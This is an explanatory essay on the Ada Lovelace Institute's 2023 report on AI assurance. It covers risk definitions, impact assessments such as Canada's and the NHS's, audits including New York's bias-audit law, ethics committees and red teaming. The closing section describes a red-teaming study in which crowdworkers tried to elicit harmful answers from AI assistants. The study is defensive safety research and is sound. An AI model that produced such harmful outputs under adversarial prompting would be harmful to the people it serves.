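# The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 report on AI assurance

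## What the report set out to do and how it defines risk

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?*, published in July 2023, is a 42-page survey of the methods that companies, governments and outside researchers use to find, check and reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It ends with advice to the UK Government on making those methods work together. The Institute is a British research body. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set it up in 2018 and funds it. Jenny Brennan wrote the report, with substantial contributions from Lara Groves, Elliot Jones and Andrew Strait.

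A research programme of the UK culture department (DCMS) funded the work through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. UKRI supplied some initial hypotheses and specified the outputs it wanted, which probably explains why the research questions are ones a civil servant would ask. The findings are the Institute's own and do not represent DCMS policy.

### The white paper and the research questions

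In March 2023 the UK government published a white paper, a formal statement of planned policy, on AI regulation. Ministers wanted existing regulators to apply five shared principles, each within its own field. They recognised that many AI risks do not fall within one regulator's remit and may therefore go unaddressed, so the white paper proposed several central functions, including a cross-sectoral risk assessment function. Officials would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, rank the known ones, look for new ones, and work out with regulators who was responsible for contested areas. They would also monitor improbable but very severe risks, such as existential risk from artificial general intelligence. The government acknowledged that its approach meant tolerating some risk, so much of the function's work would be deciding which risks warranted intervention.

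Brennan and her co-authors thought that this function could help to coordinate and standardise a fragmented practice. Their six research questions cover much of what such a unit would need to know:

1. What broad areas of risk do AI systems pose in different contexts?
2. How should regulators and policymakers respond to different kinds of risk?
3. Which processes can assess a risk, including its likelihood and the significance of its effects?
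4. Who should carry out the assessments: the developer, the buyer, the regulator?
5. How can people check, monitor and reduce risks over a system's life?
6. What would an effective assessment "ecosystem" need?

There is no standard process for assessing AI risk, and practitioners lack a common vocabulary. Some bodies call their method a framework and others a toolkit, and what one organisation calls an impact assessment another calls an audit. Most of the methods share a few components, from identifying risks to communicating them. But a team can complete an assessment and then ignore it, so assessment alone does not prevent harm. Other people must be able to check what the team found and whether it acted. The Institute therefore uses the word "ecosystem" for an arrangement in which auditors, ethics committees, regulators and independent researchers, among others, each carry out or verify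 part of the work.

Later research supports the report's finding that the field is disordered. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), which drew on interviews with 15 professionals and experts, still described the field as fragmented and its efforts as largely ad hoc. Groves had contributed to the 2023 report, so the study is not fully independent, but its interviews were new evidence.

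### Risk, impact and harm

The Institute takes its definition of risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which wrote it for the security and privacy of information systems. It defines risk as a function of how much harm an event would do and how likely the event is. A severe but improbable failure can carry about as much risk as a mild and frequent one. The definition does not specify how to combine the two quantities, but multiplication is a common choice. Under the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), a set of guidance for public bodies, a team scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 each and multiplies the scores.

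The report distinguishes risk from impact and harm. An impact is any potential outcome of a system, good or bad, a risk is a potential bad outcome, and a harm is a bad outcome that has occurred. If a hospital plans to use AI to read scans, faster diagnosis and missed tumours are both impacts, and missed tumours are also a risk. If the system then misses a patient's tumour and treatment comes too late, that is a harm. The Institute acknowledges that people sometimes use the three words interchangeably when they name and discuss methods.

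The size of a harm also depends on who bears it, so the Institute counts "a risk to who?" among the most important questions in any evaluation. A technology company may think first of its finances and reputation, while a policymaker or a member of the public thinks of people and society. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that worked on trustworthy AI, takes the narrower view. It describes risk assessment as a search for risks that might disrupt the business doing the assessing, which a firm could do without considering anyone else. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) widened that description to include bias, privacy and malicious use alongside reputation. The 2026 toolkit falls between the two, defining a risk by its effect on "your objectives" but providing separate impact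 scales for the organisation and for the service user or citizen.

To see how those separate scales work, suppose a mortgage lender plans to let an AI tool set its interest rates and identifies two risks. There is a 5% to 20% chance that running costs will exceed the budget by £300,000, and a 20% to 50% chance that the tool will overcharge applicants from one ethnic group by £25,000 each over the life of the loan. The lender expects hardly anyone to notice the overcharging and puts its own loss from it below £10,000. These figures are hypothetical, but the scores are based on the toolkit's thresholds.

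| Risk | Likelihood | Impact on lender | Lender's score | Impact on applicant | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs exceed budget | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Tool overcharges one group | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

The lender would deal with its budget first, while an applicant from the affected group would want it to deal with overcharging first. They agree on both likelihoods, and neither has miscalculated. A single combined score doesn't settle the disagreement, because the toolkit lets a team either take the highest impact score or give each outcome a weight. Taking the highest score puts overcharging first, by 12 to 8. With weights, the budget comes first if the lender's own losses carry more than two-thirds of the total weight. Whoever chooses the weights decides whose losses matter most.

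### Four ways of sorting AI risks

The Institute describes four ways researchers sort AI risks. It does not attempt a complete list because people use AI in too many settings and disagree about what counts as AI.

Risks can be grouped **by type of harm**, including physical and emotional harm, harm to equality, human rights infringements and harm to society at large. The white paper groups its examples in the same way, listing deepfake pornography under human rights and a biased credit-scoring tool under fairness. On its own, such a list doesn't show what caused the harm. A chatbot may give a racist answer because of its training text or because a user set out to provoke one, and the two causes need different remedies. Some researchers therefore separate harms of design from harms of use. For a large language model (LLM), a system that generates text after training on vast quantities of it,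 poor coverage of languages other than English is a problem of training, while the spread of misinformation is a problem of use.

An assessor can look for risks by scenario, imagining the best case, the worst case, a failure of the system, a failure of the process around it, or deliberate misuse. One scenario in the literature is "transfer context bias", where an organisation uses a system built for one context in another for which it is unsuitable. For example, a rural clinic might install a diagnostic tool built on data from a city hospital. An assessor who imagines only failures may miss the harm a system does when it works as intended, as when companies design social media algorithms to extract and monitor users' behaviour, which threatens their privacy. Scenarios also tend to be single events, so an assessor who relies on them may overlook harm that builds up slowly, or focus on the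 event and forget to ask whom it would hurt.

Risk can be defined by technology, because particular kinds of model have characteristic risks. Researchers have listed the risks of LLMs, which include discrimination, hate speech, information hazards, malicious use, and environmental and socioeconomic damage. Others have done similar work on deepfakes. One advantage of this approach is that developers can consult such a list before they have any customers. However, the list doesn't cover the setting in which a model is used. The same LLM might draft advertisements for one client and answer patients' questions for another, and a false statement matters far more to the patients. New technologies may also have risks that nobody has catalogued yet.

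Risks can be grouped by domain of use. Healthcare and education each raise their own problems, and researchers have written taxonomies of AI harms for the economy and the environment. This approach takes account of the setting in which AI is used, but it divides risks by sector. A health regulator and a financial regulator might each draw up a good list and both miss a fault in a general-purpose model that hospitals and banks rely on. The white paper gave gaps like this as its reason for calling for a central risk function.

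The four ways of grouping risks, by harm, technology, scenario and domain, overlap a good deal. The Institute cites the same taxonomy of language-model risks under both harm and technology, and one article on algorithms and economic justice under harm, scenario and domain. The four work better as questions to ask in turn about one system than as separate categories for sorting risks. Even together they give only a starting point, because a particular system's risks depend on details that no general list contains, and someone has to assess the system to find them.

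### What "assurance" means

Brennan and her co-authors define three terms, but not "assurance", although that word is in their title. An impact assessment explores how a system will affect people or society, for good or ill. A risk assessment is very similar but looks at the likelihood of harmful outcomes. An algorithmic audit is external scrutiny of a system or of the processes around it.

A month earlier, the UK Government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had published its *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, which defines assurance as "measuring, evaluating and communicating" whether an AI system meets relevant criteria. Those criteria may be regulations, standards, ethical guidelines or an organisation's own values. Measuring means gathering evidence about how the system behaves, evaluating means judging that evidence against the criteria, and communicating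 means passing the result to whoever needs it.

The idea of assurance comes from accountancy. CDEI explains that an assurance engagement there normally has three parties: one responsible for what is being examined, a practitioner who examines it, and a user who relies on the conclusion. For company accounts, these might be the company, its auditor and an investor. A developer, an outside assessor and a hospital deciding whether to buy might fill the same roles for an AI system.

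The UK government's 2024 guide later changed the wording, defining assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the *trustworthiness* of AI systems. Groves and colleagues adopted that version, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) also describes assurance as a way to demonstrate trustworthiness. The earlier wording is more exacting, because anyone who claims to have assured a system must say what they checked it against.

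Assurance fits some risks better than others. An assessor can test a system's accuracy against an agreed threshold. Whether a single decision was fair is a more open question, and CDEI accepted that rules cannot settle such questions without individual judgement. A risk assessment often begins before anyone knows which criterion will matter. The government nevertheless counts risk and impact assessments as assurance techniques, and Groves and colleagues note that people often use "audit" to mean assurance as a whole.

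The other term in the title, the AI lifecycle, is the UK government's term for everything that happens to a system from inception to decommissioning. DSIT divides it into seven stages: scoping, data gathering and preparation, modelling and design, development, deployment, live operation and monitoring, and retirement. It matters when a system is checked because its behaviour can change with new data, and because using it in a hospital or school may expose risks that no one could see in the laboratory. An impact assessment can begin at scoping, but in DSIT's scheme a bias audit, which examines a system's inputs and outputs for unfair treatment, has to wait until development.

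### How the Institute did the work

The report is a desk review. The researchers searched databases of academic work and of "grey" literature, meaning reports and guidance published outside academic journals. They found more material through snowball sampling among people who work on AI risk management, where one contact or source leads to the next. They also analysed draft laws, mainly from the UK and Europe, but only those for which they could find a text or documentation in English. The Institute acknowledges that a wider range of languages and political contexts would have improved the analysis. The report lists no search terms or rules for including or excluding sources, so another team could not repeat the search exactly.

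Most of the access dates in the footnotes fall between January and March 2023, so much of the reading was done by about the time the white paper came out. The report describes drafts of both the EU's AI Act, which was still being negotiated, and the UK's Online Safety Bill, which had not yet become law.

A more serious limit is that the Institute's comparison of ten methods does not show whether a system that went through one of them did less harm than it would have done otherwise. The Institute compares the methods by who takes part, when in the lifecycle the work happens, whether anyone publishes the results, whether the method is compulsory and how widely organisations have adopted it. The Institute created one of the ten itself, an impact assessment for access to NHS medical images, and the comparison has no outside evaluator. Measuring results would have been difficult in early 2023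 anyway, because at least five of the methods were either not yet in use or had no published record of use, and the Institute complained that few assessments of real AI systems were available to study.

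## How risk and impact assessments work

An assessment of an AI system is mostly a set of questions that a team discusses and answers in writing. Governments and companies took the technique from fields such as finance, environmental planning and data protection. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that most AI assessments share five components: identifying risks, ranking them, planning how to reduce them, monitoring them and communicating the results.

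### The five components

Suppose a city council wants to buy software that picks out benefit claims for fraud checks. To identify the risks, its staff would first describe the software, the data behind it and the people it will affect. They would then hold a workshop to work through prompts about what could go wrong. The prompts might come from a list of human rights, from known problems with this kind of software, or from best-case and worst-case scenarios. The workshop would produce a list of possible harms, which might include the software singling out disabled people because their claims are more complicated.

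Whether the assessment lists that harm depends on who takes part. If none of the participants has ever claimed a benefit, they may not think of it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), an earlier study of one family of methods, similarly warns that the people who run a project usually also control its assessment, so they can miss effects that are obvious to the people affected.

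The council can't deal with every harm at once, so it ranks them by how likely and how serious they are, how many people they would affect, and who those people are. Some methods score the harms, and others describe them in writing. The Institute calls ranking subjective. As with the mortgage lender's two risks, the order depends on whether the council's losses or the claimants' losses matter more.

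Staff then write down how they will address each serious harm. They might test the software's error rate on disabled claimants, or have an official review every flagged claim before any payment stops. When an outside party leads the assessment, it can usually only recommend such steps. The plan should include the option of not going ahead if the risks are too great. This is much easier before the council has signed a contract, which is one reason to assess early.

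The council also has to plan when to repeat the assessment. It could do so at regular intervals, at a set stage such as just before launch, or whenever the system changes significantly. Deciding which changes are significant is difficult. If the supplier retrains the software every month, no single update may seem large enough to justify a new assessment, but after a year the council could be running a very different system. Many methods therefore add a fixed review date.

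Publishing the results lets outsiders check what the council considered. The Institute found that public bodies are commonly advised to publish, but that practice among companies was inconsistent. One company may release a summary while another doesn't disclose that it did an assessment. Outsiders can't tell whether a company that discloses nothing has assessed its product.

### Ten methods compared

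The Institute profiled ten methods. Several came from public bodies, including the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU) and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, designed one for the public sector. Human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) began in international development, and technology companies later adopted them. The table describes the methods as they stood in July 2023.

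| Method | Who assesses | When | Voluntary or required | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) | The public body's own team | Start of design, then again before deployment | Required | Yes, on a government website |
| Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithm Impact Assessment | A mixed team in the public body | Before deciding to use an algorithm | Voluntary | Yes, through links in public algorithm records |
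| HRIAs in the technology industry | Usually an outside party | Varies; many published examples came after launch | Voluntary | Sometimes |
| Microsoft's Responsible AI Impact Assessment | An internal team | Before development, then yearly and when uses or release expand | Voluntary | No |
| Council of Europe framework (HUDERAF) | The project team, with affected people | From design onwards | Not yet in use; tied to a draft treaty | Recommended |
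| Alan Turing Institute's stakeholder impact assessment | The project team, with public consultation | At design, after development and after deployment | Voluntary | Unclear |
| NHS AIA | The applicant team, with a public panel and a committee | Before access to data, then at intervals | Would be a condition of access | Recommended for successful applicants |
| Google's SMACTR | Internal staff | During development, before launch | Voluntary | No formal requirement |
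| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Developers, vendors and other parties | Throughout the lifecycle | Voluntary | No formal requirement |
| ICO AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit | The organisation using AI | At each stage of the lifecycle | Voluntary | Unclear |

Canada's was the only one of the ten assessments that a government already required. Nearly all of the assessments begin before a system is in use, when changing the design is cheapest.

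The methods differ more than they appear to in the table. HUDERAF is a programme of work in which a team does a preliminary risk analysis, finds and consults the people affected, assesses the impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and writes an "assurance case" that documents the risks and what it plans to do about them. The ICO's toolkit is a spreadsheet of prompts about data protection, with space for notes. Researchers from Google's Ethical AI team and elsewhere present SMACTR, which stands for scoping, mapping, artefact collection, testing and reflection, as an internal audit. A public body could reasonably use several of these methods at once. The Turing researchers meant theirs to be used alongside the data protection and equality assessments that UK bodies already do.

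### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's AIA applies to government systems that help make an administrative decision about a client, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The rule covers systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, except national security systems. The Treasury Board, which issues the rule, recommends a team that includes people who understand the service's recipients, its business processes, its data and the system's design. The team completes the questionnaire when design begins and again before deployment, so the second version should show whether the finished system matches the plan.

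The questionnaire described in the Institute's 2023 report has 81 questions, 48 about risk and 33 about mitigation. A year earlier, Institute researchers had counted 60 questions in eight sections, and later versions have more than 100. The questions cover the technology, the data and the kind of decision involved. They also cover four categories of impact: people's rights, their health and wellbeing, their economic interests, and the sustainability of ecosystems.

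The answers about risk add up to a raw impact score, which places the system in one of four levels. A score of up to 25% of the maximum is level I (little or no impact), and a score above 75% is level IV (very high impact). The answers about mitigation produce a separate score, and a team that earns at least 80% of the available points can take 15% off the raw score. A system that scores 55% for risk is at level III, but with enough mitigation it falls to level II. Higher levels bring stricter duties. At levels III and IV, for example, a human must make the final decision. The deduction is all or nothing, so a team with 79% of the mitigation points has a strong incentive to add one more safeguard, even if the system needs a different one more.

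Departments score themselves, and publication is the main outside check on their answers. By February 2022, almost two years after the rule took effect, the government's website had only four completed assessments. This may be because few systems met the definition or because departments weren't completing the form.

### The NHS assessment, step by step

The Institute designed the NHS version with the NHS AI Lab, a programme to speed up the use of AI in health care. It was meant for the National Medical Imaging Platform, a planned collection of medical images that companies and researchers could use to train and test AI. When the work began, it was not certain that the platform would be built. In its 2021 agreement with the NHS, *MoU for algorithmic impact assessment project*, the Institute promised to set out steps for a trial "if the NHS AI Lab were to set up" the platform. The researchers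 reviewed the literature, interviewed twenty people and then developed the process in stages, according to *Event round-up*, the trade association techUK's account of a talk on the project.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *NMIP algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) is a seven-step guide for applicants, such as a company that wants chest scans to train a system for finding early lung cancer.

1. The company holds a "reflexive exercise", in which staff examine their own assumptions. They meet for two or three hours, and a notetaker spends another hour or two writing up the answers. They describe the project, discuss ethical issues such as privacy and the loss of clinical skills, and imagine the best and worst cases, both when the system works as intended and when it fails. They then list the possible harms and rate each for importance, urgency, difficulty and detectability. Likelihood, which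 is half of the usual definition of risk, is not one of the four ratings.

2. The company sends the completed template to a Data Access Committee with its application. The committee filters out applicants who don't meet its screening criteria.

3. The NHS runs a three-hour workshop on the project with 8 to 12 paid members of a panel, chosen to reflect the people the system might affect. The company has 20 minutes to explain its system in plain English and then answers questions for another 20. The panel spends 45 to 60 minutes on possible impacts, while the developers watch and speak only if the facilitator needs a technical point cleared up. An independent "critical friend" who knows about technology and society helps the panel with its questions. An NHS rapporteur takes notes, which the participants check.

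4. The company revises its template in light of what it heard. The guide allows one to three hours for this, and a further four hours for panel members to review the changes.

5. The committee reads the revised template and the rapporteur's account, then grants or refuses access. Its members come from social science, biomedical science, computer science, and law or data ethics.

6. If the company succeeds, it has two weeks to add responses to the committee's concerns before the NHS publishes the assessment. Unsuccessful applicants may publish theirs if they wish, and the committee may release anonymised observations about them.

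7. The company revisits the assessment after two years, or sooner if the product's function, scope or users change significantly. The committee can also set its own date.

The company spends about 7 to 11 hours on meetings and writing, not counting preparation or the number of staff involved. That is a modest amount of time to spend for access to NHS data. The NHS does much of the remaining work, which includes recruiting the panel, running the workshop and preparing extra evidence for the committee.

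Step 5 gives the process its force, because the committee decides whether the company gets the images it wants. The committee also has the rapporteur's notes, so it can check whether the company left out an awkward point from the workshop. It probably has less influence once the company has the images, and a company it rejects could still build the product with data from elsewhere. Since the NHS would publish only successful assessments, the public might never learn what worried the committee about a rejected one.

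The 2023 report overstates the panel's role. It describes a panel of "patients, doctors and nurses" that helps to rank the risks. Under the guide, the company rates the harms and decides how to revise its template. The panel consists of patients and members of the public, and a clinician should "ideally" attend as an adviser. The panel can raise a harm that the company missed and can object to the revision, but it has no vote on the ranking or the application.

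### Whether the NHS pilot went ahead

The government announced a pilot in February 2022, but it was still only planned when the Institute's report came out 17 months later. NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI*, a web page last edited in February 2026, describes the AIA as "being trialled" for access to national imaging collections such as the National Covid-19 Chest Imaging Database, but a banner on the same page describes the programme as completed. The NHS seems to have begun, or at least prepared, a trial on the Covid database, which already existed. No results appear to be public, so it isn't clear whether any applicant went through all seven steps.

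There is no public sign that the imaging platform ever opened. NHS England's undated page *AI Imaging* still describes it as a plan to extend the Covid database to a wider range of images. Lack of money may have been part of the reason. Digital Health News' *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m* (2024) reported that the health department had cut the AI Lab's total budget from a promised £250 million to £139 million, though the article does not link the cut to the platform.

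An outside team evaluated the AI Lab as a whole between March and December 2024. The University of Edinburgh's *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab* summarises the team's findings on financial returns, patient care and the obstacles to adopting AI, but gives none on the AIA. There is still no public evidence that the workshops in the AIA, the Institute's most detailed example, uncover harms that developers miss or lead developers to change their products.

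### Google's celebrity recognition tool

The Institute's other worked example is a real human rights impact assessment (HRIA). Google was developing a tool that finds celebrities in images and video by matching faces against a database of actors, athletes and other well-known people. It planned to offer the tool to selected media companies, which could use it to label their archives. During development, Google commissioned BSR, a consultancy that advises businesses on sustainability and human rights, to carry out the assessment.

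BSR worked with Google's product team and the staff responsible for its AI principles. Its method drew on the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, including consultation with people the product might affect and particular attention to vulnerable groups. The published account gives little other detail about the method. BSR identified risks to privacy, freedom of expression, security, children's rights, non-discrimination and access to culture. Among other things, it recommended that Google include only people who had voluntarily sought media attention, which would exclude, for instance, someone who became well known as the victim of a crime. BSR also advised customers to do their own human rights impact assessments, since a broadcaster's use of the tool could raise problems that Google's does not.

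BSR assessed the tool once, before launch, and there was no clear requirement for another assessment. It considered hypothetical uses but did not later study how customers used the tool. If a customer had used it on footage of a protest, for example, BSR would not have learned of this through the assessment process. BSR published an executive summary, and Google linked to BSR's account when it announced the product. But the Institute could not establish whether Google passed the recommendations on to customers within the product, or told the celebrities in its database about them.

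BSR was more independent of the product team than an NHS applicant would be, because NHS applicants assess themselves. But Google was both BSR's client and the only party that could act on its advice. BSR could not stop the launch, whereas the NHS committee could have refused access to the data. As written, the NHS design also does better on repeat assessment and public involvement. However, comparing it with BSR's finished assessment favours the NHS design, because it is still a plan and any problems in carrying it out have not yet had a chance to appear.

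### Which assessments were compulsory

In its summary, the Institute lists the EU, the USA, Brazil and Canada as "mandating assessments for various AI systems". The body of the report supports this fully only for Canada. The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, requires very large online platforms to assess their risks every year, and EU data protection law already required assessments for high-risk uses of personal data. But the broader duty in the AI Act was still a proposal from the European Parliament. Brazil's measure was a draft. The American measure, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, was a bill that had lapsed when the congressional term ended in January 2023, six months before the report came out. Several US states also had proposals that were not yet law.

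Progress since then has been uneven:

- The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, with a narrower duty than Parliament had wanted. Fundamental rights assessments apply to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for such systems to as late as December 2027.

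- The Council of Europe opened its AI treaty for signature in September 2024, and its AI committee adopted a version of the assessment method, now called HUDERIA, that November. States that join the treaty must have some way of assessing and reducing risks, but they don't have to use HUDERIA.

- Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that would require impact assessments for high-risk systems. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which had not voted on it by the end of 2025.

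- In the USA, sponsors reintroduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2023 and again in 2025. The 2023 version lapsed like its predecessor, and the 2025 version will do the same in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The UK has gone further than the Institute's list suggests. The Online Safety Bill became law in October 2023, and online platforms must now assess the risk of illegal content on their services, including how their recommendation algorithms might spread it. UK data protection law also requires an assessment before any high-risk processing of personal data, which covers many AI systems. No one has a general legal duty to assess an AI system that falls outside both laws, even if it reaches the British public.

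## Audits, red teaming and other checks

A team can identify a risk and then do nothing about it, so the Ada Lovelace Institute follows its ten assessment methods with others that let different people check whether the team acted. These are audits, oversight committees, red teaming, safety checklists, documentation of models and data, and public registers.

### Four kinds of audit

People use "AI audit" for at least four practices. The Institute explains what each one examines but not what it would miss.

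A **technical audit** tests one hypothesis about a system, usually by looking at its inputs and outputs. An auditor might test whether the council's fraud software from the earlier example wrongly flags disabled people more often than other people, but the result wouldn't show whether the software has other problems. Companies can audit their own systems, and outside researchers, journalists and activists can audit them too.

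A **compliance audit** checks whether a development team has completed the steps or met the benchmarks that a law requires. The Institute expected third-party auditors to carry out these audits, as they do for company accounts. If the law requires only paperwork, a system could pass and still treat people unfairly.

In a **regulatory inspection**, a regulator uses legal powers to investigate and test a system. It may do so to monitor the system routinely, follow up a suspected breach or verify a company's claims. The Institute's examples are the powers over social media algorithms in the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's online safety legislation. A regulator can demand data that a journalist could not get, but it can investigate only matters within its remit.

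A **sociotechnical assessment** looks at how a system affects the people and institutions around it. Assessors might check whether council officials stop examining the evidence themselves once the software has flagged a claim. The Institute doesn't specify who does this work, and considers it closer to an impact assessment than to an audit. The broad scope is useful, but the assessment relies heavily on judgement, so two teams could reach different conclusions about the same system.

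In a hypothetical technical audit, an auditor takes a random sample of 2,000 past benefit claims. Officials investigate each claim to establish whether it was honest, and the auditor then runs the software on the same claims.

| | Disabled claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the sample | 400 | 1,600 |
| Honest claims | 380 | 1,520 |
| Honest claims wrongly flagged | 57 (15%) | 76 (5%) |
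| Fraudulent claims | 20 | 80 |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 4 (20%) | 16 (20%) |

The software makes 153 mistakes in 2,000 claims, so its supplier could truthfully advertise it as 92% accurate. It also misses the same share of fraud among disabled claimants as among other claimants. But honest disabled claimants are three times as likely as other honest claimants to face an investigation. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 14 percentage points. If the sample had included only 20 honest disabled claimants, three wrong flags would have produced the same 15% rate, and the auditor could not have ruled out chance.

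This audit doesn't show why the gap exists, whether officials correct the wrong flags before anyone loses money, or how the software treats a group that the auditor didn't think to compare. According to *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), prominent bias audits concentrate on consequential uses such as hiring and child protection, and discovering new harms gets too little attention.

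The Institute uses the word "audit" inconsistently. It defines audits as external scrutiny that usually happens after a system is in use, but it also says that companies run technical audits on themselves and that some people call a sociotechnical assessment an "internal audit". SMACTR, one of its ten assessment methods, is an internal audit that a company's staff complete before launch. If a supplier told the council that its product had been audited, the council would still need to ask who audited it, when, and against what criteria.

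Other researchers have had the same difficulty. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that do algorithmic audits or closely related work. They found that audits were "poorly defined" and that it was hard to verify claims to have done one. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) still described the field as "muddled and imprecise".

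### New York's bias audits

In July 2023, the month the Institute's report came out, New York City became the first jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. Its Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates or choose whom to promote. Every year they must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias and must publish a summary of the results. They must also tell candidates that they use the tool.

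The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool scores 0.3 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

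An impact ratio doesn't measure mistakes. The council's software clears 327 of the 400 disabled claimants and 1,460 of the 1,600 others, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. The software would satisfy the four-fifths rule even though it wrongly flags honest disabled people at three times the rate of others. New York's audits would not have tested for this problem anyway, because they don't cover disability.

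Few employers have published audits. In late 2023, Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 students search for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The employers were mostly firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so the sample may not represent lower-paid work.

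The employers without reports may not have broken the law, because it applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and two firms with identical software could reach different answers. Of 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said it didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are breaking the law.

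Lara Groves and Andrew Strait, who contributed to the Institute's 2023 report, also worked on *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), a study of the auditors. The researchers interviewed 17 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and from the vendors that build the tools. They also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Wright and colleagues, drawing on the same interviews, report that some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer may have good reason not to publish, since a low ratio could help someone sue it.

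This makes the published results hard to trust. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386, yet auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. The interviews also revealed some benefits. In *Code & conduct* (2024), the Institute's follow-up report, Groves credits the law with creating a standard test and prompting some companies to adopt wider safeguards.

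Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all the published audits they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. That is compatible with the earlier count of nine in 386, because each audit contains many ratios and a single one below 0.8 is enough to include it in the 53%.

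The larger problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. If the hiring tool described above had also assessed 20 people of unknown sex, and all were women who didn't advance, the women's selection rate would fall to 40 out of 120 and their impact ratio to 0.67. If all 20 were women who advanced, the ratio would rise to 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the figure was 28%. Some audits didn't use real applicants, and at least one used scores from a random number generator instead of a hiring tool.

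Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

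New York's experience is strong evidence against relying on publication alone, but weaker evidence against audits in general, because employers could decide that the law didn't cover them, and those it did cover had no duty to fix a biased tool. The city's rules also left too much to the auditor, who, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, largely decides how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

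The EU's Digital Services Act is harder to avoid because it requires annual independent audits of any online platform or search engine with more than 45 million users. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) still lists restricted access to data and uncertainty about which fairness measure to use as problems for auditors generally. No one knows whether hiring in New York has become fairer, as the records available to Wright and colleagues were insufficient to tell.

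### Ethics committees

Oversight bodies and ethics committees can intervene before a system exists to audit. They review proposals, monitor projects, and make recommendations or binding decisions about how a team may develop or use AI. The Institute's example is the West Midlands Police Data Ethics Committee. Universities have similar committees for academic research, and AI companies increasingly have their own. A committee could also review an impact assessment and decide what action should follow.

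The Institute gives no limits for this method, but one seems to be that some committees can only advise an organisation and so depend on its goodwill. The NHS data committee, by contrast, could have refused a company the images it wanted. A further difficulty is that members of a company's internal committee may work for the people whose projects they review.

### Red teaming

In red teaming, people act as adversaries and try to make a system fail. The practice began in computer security, and AI developers adopted it to look for harmful outputs. Unlike a technical audit, it needn't begin with a precise hypothesis, so testers can find problems that nobody had listed. The Institute doesn't say when in a system's lifecycle red teaming should happen. Testers need a working model, so presumably they can start during development and continue after release.

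The Institute's example is an early study by the AI company Anthropic. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 US crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get harmful answers from an AI assistant. The assistant ran on models of three sizes, with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). There were four versions of each:

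- a plain language model;
- a model with example conversations in its prompt that showed helpful, honest and harmless behaviour;
- a model that generated 16 answers, from which a scoring system picked the least harmful;
- a model that the researchers had trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless.

The workers didn't know which version they had. At each turn they saw two answers and chose the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers used the choices to train the scoring system, so red teaming also provided data for making models safer.

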